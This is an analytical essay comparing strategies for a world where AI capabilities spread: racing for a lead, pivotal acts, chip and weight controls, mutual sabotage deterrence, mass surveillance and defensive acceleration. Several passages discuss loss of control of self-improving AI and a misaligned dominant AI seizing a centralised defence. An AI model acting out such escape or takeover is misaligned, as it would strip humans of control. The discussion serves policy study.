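Kokotajlo and Buterin agree on more than their exchange suggests. Kokotajlo accepts that longer timelines leave more room for defences and that relying on one dominant AI is dangerous. Buterin wants to slow superintelligence down. They differ mainly over whether defenders will have trustworthy AI nearly as capable as the attacker. Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write a scenario showing who would build the defensive tools, and when, because he expected the plan to fail on those details.

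### Where step 6 holds

The evidence for step 6 varies by threat. In the table, "unsupported" means there is no good reason yet to expect defences to be ready, though defence may still be possible.

| Threat | Status of step 6 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software that its maker can repair | Supported so far | Large companies found and fixed many flaws during their head start in 2026 |
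| Attacks on organisations that install patches slowly | Unsupported | Many stayed exposed after repairs were available |
| A person using AI to make a known pathogen | Untested | AI gave novices little measurable help in 2025, but models have improved and screening is incomplete |
| A very contagious engineered disease after its release | Unsupported | Defence would need almost everyone to adopt measures that take years to install |
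| Attempted takeover with trustworthy rival systems close behind | Untested | Nobody knows whether developers can build such rivals in time |
| Attempted takeover by a system far ahead of all others | Unsupported | Buterin himself considers defence unrealistic in this case |

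## Other conclusions from the same premise: racing, pivotal acts and restricted access

Step 4 is a forecast that every capability will spread, and people who accept it have reached very different conclusions about what to do. Some want their own country to reach each new level of capability first. Some think that whoever first builds a very powerful AI should use it to stop everyone else from building one. Others would keep dangerous models away from terrorists, or watch the whole population closely enough to catch an attacker in time. Each plan depends on beliefs beyond step 4, just as the case for defence depends on step 6.

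### Racing to keep a lead

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, describes a camp within AI safety that wants to race to superintelligence safely. Its members typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for their own group to build it first. But if several developers will get there within months of one another, being first helps only if the winner can control what it has built and use its lead before the others catch up.

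Dario Amodei set out the best-known version of this strategy for countries in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same bargain than to compete.

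Amodei called this an "entente" strategy. *Life Liberty and Superintelligence*, in Arena Magazine, describes his vision as perhaps securing the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. Tegmark reports that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

Such a lead seems unlikely to last long enough, since the measured lags of six or seven months leave little time to build new weapons and win over other countries. A short lead would be more useful if AI sped up research, but the strategy would then depend on controlling AI at the stage of development when control is hardest.

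Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. They think people would be highly likely to lose control of such a process if they ran it at full speed. Researchers could not practise the later stages on a large scale without risking disaster.

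Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024) makes a similar objection to Amodei's strategy. He thinks nobody is on course to learn how to control AGI in time, so the first country to build it would lose control of it and gain nothing by winning the race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the American lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. He also doubts that a slightly better model brings military domination, since manufacturing, energy and logistics matter too. He sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant.

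The case for racing needs both beliefs because the coalition's chance of success is *w* × *c*, where *w* is the chance that it gets there first and *c* is the chance that it can control what it builds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at full speed *w* is 90 percent and *c* is 50 percent, so the chance of success is 45 percent. If a slower pace reduced *w* to 70 percent but raised *c* to 80 percent, the chance of success would rise to 56 percent. In general, going faster helps only if it raises *w* by a larger factor than it lowers *c*.

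#### Slowing down without giving up the lead

By September 2026 Amodei had become more worried that rapid AI development could make AI harder to control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he still supported the coalition, but now wanted its members to slow down together. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

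He still wanted to stay ahead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He again backed export controls and measures against distillation, and also wanted better protection against model theft. His 2024 plan for the coalition to keep its lead depended partly on scaling up quickly, while his 2026 plan relied more on holding its rivals back.

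Amodei's case against stopping also rests on the belief that developers can control what they build. In November he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He described Anthropic's "race to the top" as setting an example in safety that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to follow, and denied that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admitted that setting an example works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. He added that a company could still set an example from second place, as Amodei had conceded.

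The columnist in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* saw a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The article draws on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which models a race between two players. The result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and how uncertain they are that the prize exists. There are four outcomes:

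| Outcome | What the players do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will carry on |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, and the laggard speeds up to overtake it |

The columnist thinks Amodei is trying to prevent Subversion with export controls. In the preprint's model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply doesn't change that view. This is a reason to share evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing. The columnist says Amodei gave such sharing one sentence, compared with three paragraphs on chips. Still, a laggard with few chips would take longer to overtake the leader, so export controls could give the leader more time to pause.

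The column also questions whether either side could verify that the other was slowing down. It reports that Amodei proposed four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. His model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement was SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators working inside the companies could tell the difference, but China would have to admit them too.

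### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a much more drastic conclusion from the spread of AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that people could not simply decide not to build AGI, because graphics processors are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five others could too. Even if the strongest groups all held back, he argued, they would only delay the danger unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

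Yudkowsky concluded that while only one or a few groups had such a system, one of them would have to use it for a pivotal act. To show how powerful the AI would have to be, he usually gave the example of one that burns every graphics processor in the world, though he didn't recommend that particular act. He thought that any system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop everyone else. The group would therefore have to align a very dangerous system and succeed on the first try. He saw no sign that anyone was on course to do this, so the essay is more an account of what success would take than a plan he expected to work.

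A pivotal act makes sense only if defences would fail, because otherwise the risk would be unnecessary. The group also needs a lead long enough to carry out the act, and other countries must not stop it first. That last condition would be hard to meet. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily spot a large American superintelligence project, and that China would not just let it finish. A project that openly planned to destroy or disable everyone else's computers would give its rivals even more reason to attack.

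Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in April 2022 that a company's intention to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before the company can act on it. People who object to the company imposing its will on the world would be less likely to join or be heard. Outsiders would trust the company less, and its competitors would have more reason to race or fight it. Critch also rejected the assumption that because the world needs a decisive change, one group has to make it alone. In a later post he proposed thinking about "pivotal processes", in which many people and institutions bring about the change together.

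A halt by treaty could be such a process. MIRI's draft would restrict chips and research on algorithms, with the aim of creating the exception Yudkowsky named in 2022, a stop to progress in both hardware and software. Someone can therefore move from favouring a pivotal act to favouring a halt without changing their mind about how AI spreads, if they become more hopeful that governments will cooperate or less hopeful that one group could align its AI. Governments might still use force to uphold a treaty, but they would have publicly agreed on the rules beforehand.

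### Keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives a rule for when a technology should spread. If it helps defenders more than attackers, governments should let it spread widely. If it helps attackers more and the harm could be catastrophic, they should restrict it. Where attackers have the advantage but the harm would stay local, Hendrycks and colleagues call the choice debatable. On this rule, whether governments should welcome the spread of AI depends on the offence–defence balance, not on falling costs.

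They think attackers have the advantage in biology, where cures take longer to develop than new threats, and in critical infrastructure, where old software often goes unrepaired for years. They expect frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser to hold up better. Evidence from 2026 fits their views on infrastructure and frequently updated software fairly well.

Their plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists begins with chips, which they would treat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also estimate their own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, precise enough to show which country they are in. They could be built to need regular authorisation, so that a smuggled chip would eventually stop working.

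Companies would also have to protect model weights and research ideas from terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it unrealistic to keep these secrets from the most capable states. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing them would drive talent abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore accept that capabilities will spread among major powers, and aim to stop them from spreading further. They recommend an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

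Developers would train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, add filters, and verify customers with a legitimate need for sensitive help. Governments would test these safeguards, partly because much of the knowledge about weapons is secret. Developers would also be partly liable if someone used their models to cause great harm, which would encourage them to keep improving their safeguards.

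#### Is the delay worth its cost?

Toner objects that these measures become less effective as training gets cheaper. Hendrycks and colleagues support their focus on chips with analyses that found a correlation of more than 95 percent between a model's training compute and its performance on standard tests. That shows that more compute tends to produce a better model, but the compute needed for a given performance can still fall, and the evidence on catch-up progress indicates that it falls quickly.

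Suppose chip controls left a terrorist group with a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have. By the earlier worked example, this would delay its own training run by roughly one to two years, or less at the fastest rates. Downloading a suitable model would help the group far more than chip controls would hinder it, which is why the proposed ban on publishing some weights matters so much.

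A one-year delay is worthwhile if the controls impose little burden or if people use the time well. The burden of chip tracking seems fairly small, since governments already license exports and most buyers have nothing to hide. Limits on what a model will do for its users are a greater burden, because they also restrict students, scientists and defenders. Someone who thinks no useful defence can be ready within the delay, and who doubts that the controls can last, has little reason to accept these burdens.

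In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposed a milder form of restricted access, focused on releases. Independent testers would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of compute for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. An open-weight release could be blocked but not reversed. Amodei thought the strongest systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and might then need tougher rules.

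### Sabotage as a brake on rivals

Denying AI to terrorists does not stop governments from racing each other, so Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage for that. They argue that a country that seeks domination through AI endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI, so the rivals will try to disable its project. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

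A government would start with espionage, then covertly damage training runs or tamper with a model's weights. If that failed, it could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Putting a data centre underground would take several times as long as building an ordinary one, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

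Deterrence requires each government to know what will provoke an attack and how it might escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals make this clear to one another, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers. Like Scher, they suggest using AI inspectors that would keep a site's secrets.

The paper rejects a halt, though its objections are mainly to a voluntary one. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armed forces want the dangerous capabilities that a pause would forbid, and that each side would cheat if nobody could check or punish it. MIRI's draft addresses cheating with inspections and authorised force, but it doesn't address the military demand, so it still depends on two governments wanting an agreement more than they want those capabilities.

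The two proposals also overlap, since Hendrycks and colleagues hope that MAIM will postpone superintelligence and even mention joint off-switches. But under a treaty, governments agree on the limit beforehand, whereas under MAIM each one decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, and a mistaken judgement could start a war. Falling costs are also a problem for MAIM. Large data centres make good targets, but if a small hidden cluster were ever enough to build superintelligence, a rival might not find it in time to sabotage it.

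Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that economic growth and better relations will eventually let several countries jointly supervise a slow, cautious intelligence recursion and share the benefits. Unlike advocates of racing, they don't think one country can safely keep a lead. They also expect the great powers to keep building stronger AI in the meantime, which MIRI does not.

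### Watching everyone

A further conclusion follows if some widely available technology would let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, people can make nuclear bombs at home from simple materials. Toner's uranium comparison is similar, except that the bomb gradually becomes easier to make.

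Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless people change how they govern themselves. At present, governments cannot reliably prevent individuals from acting in secret, countries cannot reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some would use a ruinous weapon. If one person in a million would do so, there would be 8,000 attackers among eight billion people. Even if each made only one attempt, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting past a defence, there would be a 33 percent chance of at least one success.

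Better policing is one possible response. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that continuously sends video and audio for computers to interpret, so that officers could intervene before an attack. He used the example to show how much prevention such a world might need, and did not claim to know that the hypothesis was true. He also considered restricting dangerous research, changing people's motives and strengthening global governance. A halt is a restriction on research, so a reader can accept the hypothesis without accepting surveillance.

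Anyone who chooses surveillance must believe that no adequate defence is possible, that the authorities can detect nearly every attempt, and that they will not abuse their power. The first belief is plausible for some biological weapons. There is little evidence for the other two, though AI would make surveillance recordings cheaper to interpret.

### Buterin's objection to a dominant power

Racing, a pivotal act and global surveillance all give great power to one group or authority. In *d/acc: one year later*, Vitalik Buterin objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He cites Covid, where research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne, and compulsory measures led to a political backlash. He wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that good people,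 or good AI systems, are in charge.

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin applies this to racing. If people build one dominant AI and it turns out to be misaligned, no rival will be strong enough to stop it. He also expects political pressure to tie such a system closely to the armed forces, which could make it harder to align. He therefore thinks it becomes riskier for American companies to race against China, and for well-meaning people to join a leading lab to help it win.

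The objection also applies to restricted access. Buterin considers military organisations the main source of danger and expects them to seek exemptions from any treaty on advanced hardware, which could leave them as the only ones making progress. MAIM spreads power among several states but does not protect citizens from their own governments. Amodei shares part of this worry, although his coalition would depend on powerful governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he warned that a government could use a fully automated drone army to entrench its power, because drones might obey unlawful orders that professional soldiers would refuse.

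In reply to the vulnerable world hypothesis, Buterin argues that defences should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. He thinks hunting attackers everywhere works only under a dominant power with universal surveillance, and that a powerful AI could take over a centralised defence and use it to attack. Protecting buildings, computers and bodies leaves no single system for the AI to seize.

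These arguments are strong against a race or a pivotal act, because both depend on one group's good intentions and on its AI working as intended. They are weaker against the vulnerable world hypothesis. If a black ball is a technology that no defence can stop, then defence fails by definition, and Buterin has to argue that the world will not encounter one. He also warns that when technology favours attackers, somebody may offer to protect everyone and then keep power permanently. His own reasoning therefore suggests that a dominant power becomes more likely if step 6 fails.

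### Which beliefs support which plan

The table shows the beliefs under which each plan makes the most sense. Here, "aligning" an AI means making it reliably do what the people responsible for it intend. Supporters of a halt accept step 4 for existing capabilities but reject step 5. People can combine most of these plans with better defences, even if they doubt defences will be enough.

| Does defence suffice? | Can a lead last? | Can developers align very powerful AI? | Can states cooperate? | Plan |
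|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Better if it does not | Well enough to build trustworthy defensive tools | Helpful but not essential | Defensive acceleration |
| Not without the strongest AI | Yes | Yes, even at full speed | Only among allies | Racing |
| Not without the strongest AI | Yes, if rivals have fewer chips | Yes, with more time | Allies can, rivals perhaps in part | Pacing while keeping the lead |
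| No | Long enough for one act | Well enough for one very large task | No | Pivotal act |
| Not against terrorists | No, because rivals would sabotage the leader | Not reliably yet | Enough to keep AI from terrorists and avoid war | Restricted access with the threat of sabotage |
| No | Only if one power does the watching | Well enough to run the surveillance | Yes, unless one power imposes it | Global surveillance |
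| No | No | Not soon | Yes, including on inspections | Halt |
| No | No | No | No | None of these plans works, though delay may still help |
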